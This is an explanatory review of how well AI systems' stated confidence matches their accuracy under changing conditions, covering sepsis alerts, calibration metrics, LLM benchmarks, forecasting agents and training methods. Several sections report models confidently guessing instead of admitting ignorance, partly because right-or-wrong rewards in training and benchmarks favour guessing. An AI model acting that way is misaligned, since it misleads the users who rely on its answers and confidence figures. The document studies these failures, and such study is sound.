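# Whether AI systems can report their confidence and their performance under future changes so that users can judge recommendations

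## What does a user need to know to judge an AI recommendation?

Many AI systems that give advice attach a probability to it. Hospital software may show a nurse that a patient is 80% likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A route planner may show the odds of arriving on time, and a coding assistant may rate its own patch. The user then has to follow the recommendation, override it or look further, usually without knowing how the software produced the figure.

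Suppose the sepsis alert appears in a winter when a new virus has filled the wards with feverish patients, and the software learned from the records of ordinary winters. The nurse needs to know how likely this patient is to have sepsis, and how often the alerts will be right in the coming weeks, among patients unlike those in the records. A figure for the single patient is a *stated confidence*, the probability of being right that a system attaches to one answer or recommendation. A figure for the coming weeks is a *performance projection*, an estimate of how often a system will be right, or succeed, under conditions that differ from those in which people have tested it. The 80% on the screen is only a stated confidence, and even that may be unreliable, because the software calculated it from winters when fevers had different likely causes.

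In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert that was firing spuriously because COVID-19 had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the same product's alerts across four health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure how many alerts were right. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

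### When a confidence figure is right

It takes a long run of alerts to show that 80% was the wrong figure, because a single patient either has sepsis or does not. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right, so that 80% of the alerts marked 80% turn out right, 30% of those marked 30% do, and so on. Formally, P(right | confidence = c) = c for every value c the system reports. *Discrimination* is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, and it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

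A model can discriminate well between patients without being calibrated, or the reverse, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The paper used data on 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. For a random pair of women, one with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, ADNEX gives the higher probability to the woman with the malignant tumour 91% of the time. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave that 91% unchanged, but a surgeon who relied on the new figures would withhold advanced surgery from the women who most need it. A model that gave every woman a probability of 49% would be calibrated in this group but no help in choosing between patients.

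Models used in practice can also rank patients well but give inaccurate probabilities. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that its developers tested on patients from another centre. The model still ranked patients well, but the actual number of cases was only 61% of the number its probabilities implied.

That model was *overconfident* about risk. A system is overconfident when its average stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, and underconfident when it is lower. A system that averages 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. Averages can hide errors, since a system may be overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones but show no overall difference. Finer measures, such as the Brier score, compare stated confidence with the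 outcome in each case.

The absolute level of a probability matters because people use thresholds to decide when to act. Doctors using ADNEX often set the threshold at a 10% risk of malignancy, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. If the model gives a woman a 12% risk when her real risk is 6%, she is above the threshold when she should be below it. Operating at a 6% risk would mean almost sixteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The choice of threshold is a medical judgement, and Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries proposed values from 5% to 40%.

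### How conditions change

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. If x is the input (a patient's readings, a camera image) and y is the correct answer, their joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y | x)P(x) = P(x | y)P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

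Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x), the relation between input and correct answer, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

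Under *label shift*, the outcomes P(y) become more or less common while each outcome looks the same as before. This can happen with a seasonal illness. If one patient in five on a ward has sepsis, the odds of sepsis are 1 to 4. A pattern of readings that is 16 times as common in septic patients as in others raises those odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If sepsis then falls to one patient in twenty and the pattern is still 16 times as common in septic patients, the odds start at 1 to 19 and the pattern raises them to 16 to 19, a probability of about 46%. Software that had learned the old rate would still report 80%, but anyone who knew the new rate could correct the figure by hand.

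*Concept drift* has no such easy repair, because the relation between input and correct answer itself changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two newspapers that may receive the same articles but classify them differently as "local" or "world" news, depending on where each newspaper is. What a fever indicated changed in a somewhat similar way in the spring of 2020. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls concept drift perhaps the hardest of these shifts to adapt to, since P(y | x) is exactly what a model tries to estimate. It is also hard to notice, because pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged and only outcomes can reveal it. A shift to night images, by contrast, is visible before anyone knows whether the model got them right.

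In practice, several things usually change at once. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that estimates the risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than five million US veterans. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of veterans who were admitted or died within that window fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and 19 of the model's input variables shifted markedly, including office visits and telehealth use. Among veterans the score flagged as high risk, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The lower overall rate probably explains most of this drop. If the score had still flagged the same share of veterans who were later admitted or died, and the same share of those who were not, the lower overall rate alone would have reduced the 18.3% to about 14.8%.

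### Following advice and overriding it

A nurse can misuse even a perfectly accurate figure from an AI system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. People may distrust a system but still have to rely on it. In the usage the review describes, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

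Evaluations need to count both how often people reject correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct on 75% of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of all trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases (20.8 of the 30.5 percentage points). By this count, they responded appropriately on 63.9% of trials, whereas following the AI every time would have scored 75%. Richer interfaces did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect.

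Scoring people by whether the AI turned out to be right, however, can count good decisions as mistakes. If a nurse's own judgement is right 60% of the time in such cases, and the AI reports sepsis with a well-calibrated confidence of 80%, the nurse decides well by following it, even though one in five such patients will not have sepsis. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual scoring also leads to contradictions. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, yet researchers who score by outcome find that most of the loss came from accepting bad advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. The paper instead compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever recommendation, the person's or the AI's, has the better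 expected result. *Appropriate reliance*, in this sense, means following the AI's recommendation when that is the better choice given what the person could have known at the time, and overriding it otherwise. To make that comparison, the nurse needs to know how likely the AI is to be right about this patient, on this ward, this winter.

### Where the demand comes from

Much of the demand for AI systems to report their confidence and future performance came from research on pilots and military operators. That research centers on *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening in one's surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting how it will develop in the near future. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report focused on military operations, extends the idea to the AI itself. People who oversee an AI system need to be aware of its current and projected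 performance as well as of the outside world.

The committee distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty that bear on a decision, and the sepsis alert has all of them:

- Data uncertainty concerns what goes in: a missing blood test, a faulty thermometer.
- Comprehension uncertainty concerns how the system's algorithms combine and classify the data, here whether these readings amount to sepsis.
- Projection uncertainty concerns what will happen next, for instance whether the patient will get worse overnight.
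- Decision uncertainty is how likely the chosen action, say antibiotics now, is to bring about the result that people want.

A bare "80% likely" mostly addresses comprehension. The National Academies committee also lists a system's ability to perform in upcoming situations among the things that make it predictable to users, which amounts to a performance projection. Endsley (2022), the committee's chair, asks for something similar in *Comments on AI Framework*, a letter to the US standards agency NIST. The letter says people should see the system's confidence in its assessment of events as well as its capabilities and limitations in the present context. The committee also asked for research on how to show people that a system is near its limits when the system cannot recognise this itself.

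*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), an earlier report from the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a more specific account of what to display. It proposes three levels of information that an interface can give about an *agent*, meaning a robot or program that plans and acts with some independence. For a ground robot choosing a route, level 1 covers its current state, its goal and the path it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the path and the constraints on it, such as fuel and terrain. Level 3, projection, covers the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions. It also includes reliability, likelihood of error and past performance, so stated confidence and performance projections both belong to this level. An operator does not have to go through the levels in order, and one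 in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

Chen and colleagues intended the model to reduce *misuse* (accepting the agent's plan when it is wrong) and *disuse* (rejecting it when it is right). They did not expect transparency to raise trust, and they wrote that revealing more about an unreliable system should lower it. They also expected a drawback, since each added item gives the operator more to read. They specified what to show and assumed that a sound projection would be available.

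*Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), from the US military's research agency DARPA, announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme. The programme, now complete, aimed to build learning systems that continuously assess their own performance as conditions change and report the assessment to people. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, existing systems could not communicate how complete their training was for a given task or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. With that information, commanders could choose between machines and decide how much autonomy to give each one.

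Its manager, Jiangying Zhou, explained the idea with the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has made fewer than 100 attempts. If these counts are the trials behind the percentages, and the second car has close to 100, sampling error puts the first car's true accuracy at about 88% to 92% and the second's above 94%. The second car's short record is therefore a weak reason to reject it. The passenger should worry more about whether tonight's rain resembles the rain in the records.

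Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, describe a system that the programme funded at the defence company BAE Systems. They took an image-recognition network that estimates distances to obstacles for a simulated car, and generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night. A second model learned which conditions affected the network's performance and used them to predict it. They report that this model identified more than 95% of the conditions that mattered. The result is promising for conditions that a simulator's designers thought to include, but nobody included the nurse's winter. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) explains that, in general, a machine's assessment of its competence can differ from its actual competence because the assessment relies largely on data from the machine's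 own model of the task.

To be useful, a confidence figure or projection must meet three requirements. It must be accurate. It must stay accurate when conditions change, which is when people need it most and past data support it least. It must also help the person act better. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this, and Van Calster and colleagues warn against citing good discrimination and calibration as proof that a model can aid decisions. For example, a perfectly calibrated figure of 80% doesn't change the decision of a nurse who would have called the doctor at 20%.

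## How closely does stated confidence match how often AI is right?

To check a system's confidence figures, researchers collect hundreds or thousands of answers, have the system state a probability for each, mark the answers right or wrong, and calculate a score for how well the probabilities match the results. Much of the recent evidence concerns *large language models* (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a tester can ask one for a percentage.

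### Scoring confidence

Let pᵢ be the stated confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers sort N answers into groups by stated confidence, usually ten groups of equal width. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

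ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in group b − share right in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

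AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one. The 91% for the tumour model ADNEX is an AUROC of 0.91, which measures how well the model ranks malignant tumours above benign ones.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 70 of them are right. Its scores depend on what it states:

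| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

When the system states 90% confidence for every answer, all the answers fall into one group, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.70. The Brier score averages 70 squared errors of 0.01 and 30 of 0.81. Lowering every stated confidence to 70% removes the calibration error, but the user still can't tell which 30 answers to doubt. The system in the last row is equally well calibrated, and its user knows to check the 40 doubtful answers first.

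ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers. Suppose a system states 71% confidence for 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 79% for another 50, of which 35 are right. With ten groups, each 10 points wide, all 100 answers fall in the group between 70% and 80%. The average confidence is 75% and 75 answers are right, so the ECE is 0. Groups half as wide separate the two batches and show a gap of 9 points in each. But narrower groups hold fewer answers, so chance affects their results more. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, the share that is right will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average. ECE ignores whether a gap is positive or negative, so these chance differences don't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated system will usually score above zero on a small test.

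The Brier score avoids the grouping problem, and it is also a *proper scoring rule*, which means that truthful probabilities get the best expected score. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the system states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q, so the expected score is lowest there. With q at 70%, stating 90% adds 0.04 to an unavoidable 0.21, which gives the 0.25 in the table. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. With the plain gap |p − y|, an honest 70% would have an expected score of 0.42 and a stated 100% would have 0.30, so exaggerating would give a better score.

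The unavoidable term q(1 − q) makes Brier scores harder to interpret. It is 0.25 when the system has an even chance of being right and under 0.05 when it has a 95% chance, so more information alone can improve a system's score. An overconfident system can also score well if it distinguishes likely from unlikely outcomes well enough. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) therefore report ECE next to the Brier score in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*.

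### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the stated confidence of 15 models on the same 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions by hand, and the team has kept them private so that they cannot leak into training data. Fifty are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble is after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another 50 are calculations in which one slip produces a plausible wrong answer, and 50 ask for exact words from well-known books. The last 50 are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a percentage confidence with each answer, after a prompt explaining that 25 meant a random guess among the four options.

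The table shows results for seven of the models and for a volunteer who answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question. The last column, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), is the Brier score each would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
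| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

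ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. They give that title to Claude Opus 4.6 on its Brier score, but the two scores are equal to three decimal places, and each varied by more than the difference from run to run. A better illustration is the pair in the middle of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about equally often, yet Gemini's calibration error was twice as large. A user who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either.

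Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who picks among the four options at random and states 25%. The q(1 − q) term makes this comparison favor the guesser. A model that was right half the time and always stated 50% would score 0.25, which is worse than the guesser, although it would be perfectly calibrated and right twice as often. The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison, the score each model would get by always stating its overall accuracy. Twelve of the 15 models beat that score, so their confidence figures carried information about individual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same as it would have by stating 69% every time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than it would have by always stating its overall accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored far worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's figures were either close to 25% or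 above 80%, and its answers were often wrong when the figure was high.

By the same measure, the volunteer's confidence was more informative than any model's, but this is evidence from only one person. The mix of questions also probably makes everyone's confidence look more informative than it is, since it takes little self-knowledge to be less sure about a kiosk in Madrid than about a marble. A nurse's alerts are not clearly divided into answerable and unknowable ones. Even so, models tended to be underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they stated about 25% confidence and were right more often than that, perhaps because some of the wrong options were easy to rule out.

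Refusals also distort some of the scores. The testers replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. Most refusals occurred because models declined to reproduce text from copyrighted books. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions, so its score partly reflects a copyright policy.

### Hard questions and easy ones

A larger study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), found that models were overconfident: they stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions, and registered their main analyses in advance.

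The 9-point average hides errors in both directions. On a set of school science questions, most of the models were right about 95% of the time or more and were slightly underconfident. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, GPT-o3 was right 98% of the time and stated an average confidence of 76%. The weaker models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. GPT-4o was right on 36% of these puzzles and stated 86% confidence, while GPT-o3 was right on 97% and stated 82%. Whether a question is hard therefore depends on the model, and a user who finds a question easy cannot assume that it is easy for the model.

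Psychologists call this pattern in people the *hard-easy effect*, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described in 1977. Michael and colleagues favour the simplest explanation, which is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. Suppose a model states 75% confidence on questions that it gets right 75% of the time, but its confidence changes only half as much as its accuracy. It will be underconfident on questions that it gets right 95% of the time, stating 85%, and overconfident on questions that it gets right 35% of the time, stating 55%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a test with more science trivia and fewer logic puzzles would have yielded a smaller figure than 9 points.

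Ordinary tests are a poor way to study the effect because researchers usually have to judge difficulty by intuition, and because sets of questions differ in much besides difficulty. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to avoid these problems. It asks a model to guess the age at which an American will die, given the person's sex and current age. The model also states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables supply the correct probability. The chance of dying at age i is Sᵢ × qᵢ, where Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. The true probability that a guess of g years falls within r years of the truth is the sum of these chances from age g − r to age g + r. Researchers can make the question harder or easier by changing only the margin.

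When the guess had to fall within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Widening the margin therefore raised the true probability by 82 points but stated confidence by only 46. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time across the whole test, and all but one model came within four points of that. The models' estimates of when people die were roughly right, but their stated confidence did not correctly reflect how widely ages at death vary.

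These averages combine five *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, with six other models. On LifeEval, the reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5%, close to the true figure of 54.2%, and their average ECE was 0.037. The other six stated an average of 66.5%, compared with a true figure of 52.8%, and their average ECE was 0.150. Claude Haiku 3, the worst of the six, stated about 80% on average, and its confidence barely changed when the margin did.

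Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. The team had another model check every response for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in over 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3. Without the suspect responses, fewer than 50 remained for each of these three models, too few to say much about their calibration. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of memorisation, and its ECE on the 692 responses that passed the check was also 0.037, so memorisation can't fully explain the advantage of reasoning models. The hard-easy effect also remained when the team analysed only the responses without signs of memorisation.

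A useful correction for overconfidence has to depend on how hard the question is for the model, which the user seldom knows. Taking nine points off every stated confidence figure would have worsened GPT-o3's underconfidence on the reading questions and removed less than a fifth of GPT-4o's overconfidence on the logic puzzles.

### Guessing instead of declining

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these two studies. For the newest ones, the most widely available figures concern something related but different: how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know. They come from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The authors work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test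 allows a model to decline, and the company's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting also matters, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% at medium effort.

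In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with a modest gain in accuracy. The later 59% does not necessarily mean the rate got worse, because Artificial Analysis changed the test's questions at the end of October. It removed public questions and those that most models already answered correctly, and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

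The hallucination rate does not measure calibration, because the model states no probability. A model that always guessed when it was unsure would have a rate of 100%, yet it could be perfectly calibrated if it marked those guesses "20% likely" and one in five was right. The rate also leaves out correct answers, so users cannot judge from it how far to trust the answers they receive. In 2025 results, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%. Ignoring partial answers, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions (81% of the remaining 61%), and Claude 4.5 Haiku to about 22%. Of the answers they gave, 44% of GPT-5's were right and 42% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate because it declined to answer far more often, but the answers it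 gave were no more reliable.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which counts right answers minus wrong ones and ignores refusals. If a model has a chance q of being right, the expected gain from answering is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so it should answer whenever q is above 50%. A high net score therefore requires a model to distinguish chances above 50% from chances below it. Distinguishing 60% from 95% doesn't affect the score, though it would help a user decide whether to double-check an answer.

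### Do forecasting agents err towards caution?

Forecasting is a harder test of stated confidence, because the outcome is in the future and the probability is the whole answer. Some observers think that AI agents, which search for evidence before giving a probability, have become underconfident in their forecasts. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that had to forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million ballots cast in the primary by a historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

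The examples come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show which way it usually errs. Any forecaster's worst forecasts include unlikely events that happened. Someone who gives 100 events an 8% chance each should expect about eight of them to occur, and all eight forecasts will look too cautious. One of FutureSearch's examples looks overconfident instead. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, but the peso lost about 5%.

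The word "underconfident" is also ambiguous when the question is yes or no. FutureSearch cites an 8% forecast for a United Nations ceasefire resolution that passed. The agent gave too little weight to its own reasoning, which had identified the right route to a resolution. But an 8% chance of yes is a 92% chance of no, so the forecast looks overconfident when scored against the outcome. In calibration, an underconfident forecaster gives probabilities that are too close to 50%, whichever side they favour.

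*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) provides better evidence for the claim. Four agents gave probabilities for the tournament's 104 matches. All four were underconfident about the result they thought most likely, which happened more often than their stated probabilities implied. Gemini had the lowest expected calibration error (0.068) and Claude the highest (0.116). However, favourites did better in this tournament than the betting odds implied, so a well-calibrated forecaster would probably have looked underconfident too. The agents also mostly picked the same winners, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

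Wang and colleagues tested agents built on eight models with a broader set of 287 yes-or-no questions about events after 1 July 2026, in fields from finance to weather. The agents could search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra's ECE was 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.110, although their overall accuracy was nearly the same. ECE has no sign, so these figures don't show whether either agent was overconfident or underconfident. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.06 by chance if the 287 questions were spread evenly over ten groups, so GPT-6 Astra's score may not reflect any calibration error. Claude's score is well above that level. On the 54 questions that were also on the prediction market Polymarket, the best agents roughly matched the market price.

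In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed small experiments and stated how likely particular results were. GPT-6 Astra, two other OpenAI models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high on average, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, lists overconfidence among the main risks, which is some evidence against the idea that models are generally underconfident.

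The evidence does not support a general claim that forecasting agents are underconfident, though it fits somewhat better with the narrower claim that recent Claude models tend to be. They were underconfident in the experiments and in their World Cup forecasts, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. The older Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident when Michael and colleagues showed it a set of answers, about half of them false. It gave the answers an average 96% chance of being right. An adjustment that corrects the stated confidence of one model, or one version of it, could therefore make another's less accurate.

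## How is a confidence figure produced, and can training improve it?

Sepsis software that chooses between "sepsis" and "no sepsis" calculates a probability for each before it raises an alert, so it already has a confidence figure when it answers. A language model can write any text as its answer, so developers have to choose how to get a figure from it. They can use the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, count how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, train a second program to estimate confidence from the model's internal states, or ask the model for a number. Each method needs different access to the model and fails in a different way.

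### Probabilities from inside the model

The last layer of a neural network gives each class k a score z_k, known as a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest usually serves as the confidence figure:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Language models do the same calculation to choose the next *token*, a word or part of a word. For a multiple-choice question, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) ends the prompt with a phrase such as "Final answer:" and compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D.

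Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can read these probabilities, but users of commercial models can see them only if the provider returns them. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) says that closed models frequently return them, while *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) says that most deployed systems do not.

The probabilities are often too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration got worse even as networks made fewer errors. The paper recommends *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. Developers choose the T that best fits the outcomes in labelled cases kept out of training. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. If there are two classes, a T of 2 lowers 95% to 81% and 70% to 60%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the correction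 cannot reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

A single T also moves every confidence figure in the same direction. Because of the hard-easy effect, a T that corrects overconfidence on hard questions can worsen underconfidence on easy ones. The chosen T works only for cases like those the developers used to fit it.

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in free text, because they depend on the wording as well as the content. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which lowers the probability of each wording even though both name the same city. In reasoning models, token probabilities are often too high instead, because these models usually reach an answer while reasoning. When they then write it down, its tokens have probabilities close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

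### Asking again, looking inside, or asking for a number

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The share of attempts that agree can be used as the confidence figure, so eight matching answers out of ten give 80%. This needs no special access to the model, but repeated attempts multiply the cost, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Users may also be unable to control how random the attempts are. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) had to use the provider's default randomness for Sonnet 5 because that model did not accept a randomness setting.

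Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree catches only some errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates, so low agreement would have been a good warning. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the model answered 2 or 3 every time, so at least five answers agreed on the same wrong number.

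A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a model as the model processes a question to predict whether its answer will be right. It needs access to the model's internals and training questions with known answers. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the best probes outperformed the confidence figures that the same models wrote. But a probe can fail on questions unlike those it was trained on.

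Asking a model to write its confidence as a number takes one query and works with any model, but the number may carry almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The figures written by larger recent models can be much more informative, as the Confidence Bench results showed.

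Studies comparing these methods have reached different conclusions about which is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can change whether token probabilities or written figures look better, even when the answers are identical.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because training will raise or lower the probability of a whole group of statements if doing so improves the predictions. Developers then refine the model, partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement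 learning and poor calibration after it.

The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small p is. Benchmarks create the same incentive. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

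They propose that each test question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

At a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. At 50% it is 1 point, which is the penalty Artificial Analysis uses in its net score. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

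The argument explains why models answer when they should decline. It explains less about why they write high confidence figures, because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the figure. Such a reward doesn't favor 99% over 60%, but it also doesn't correct a model that already writes 99%.

### A reward for honest confidence

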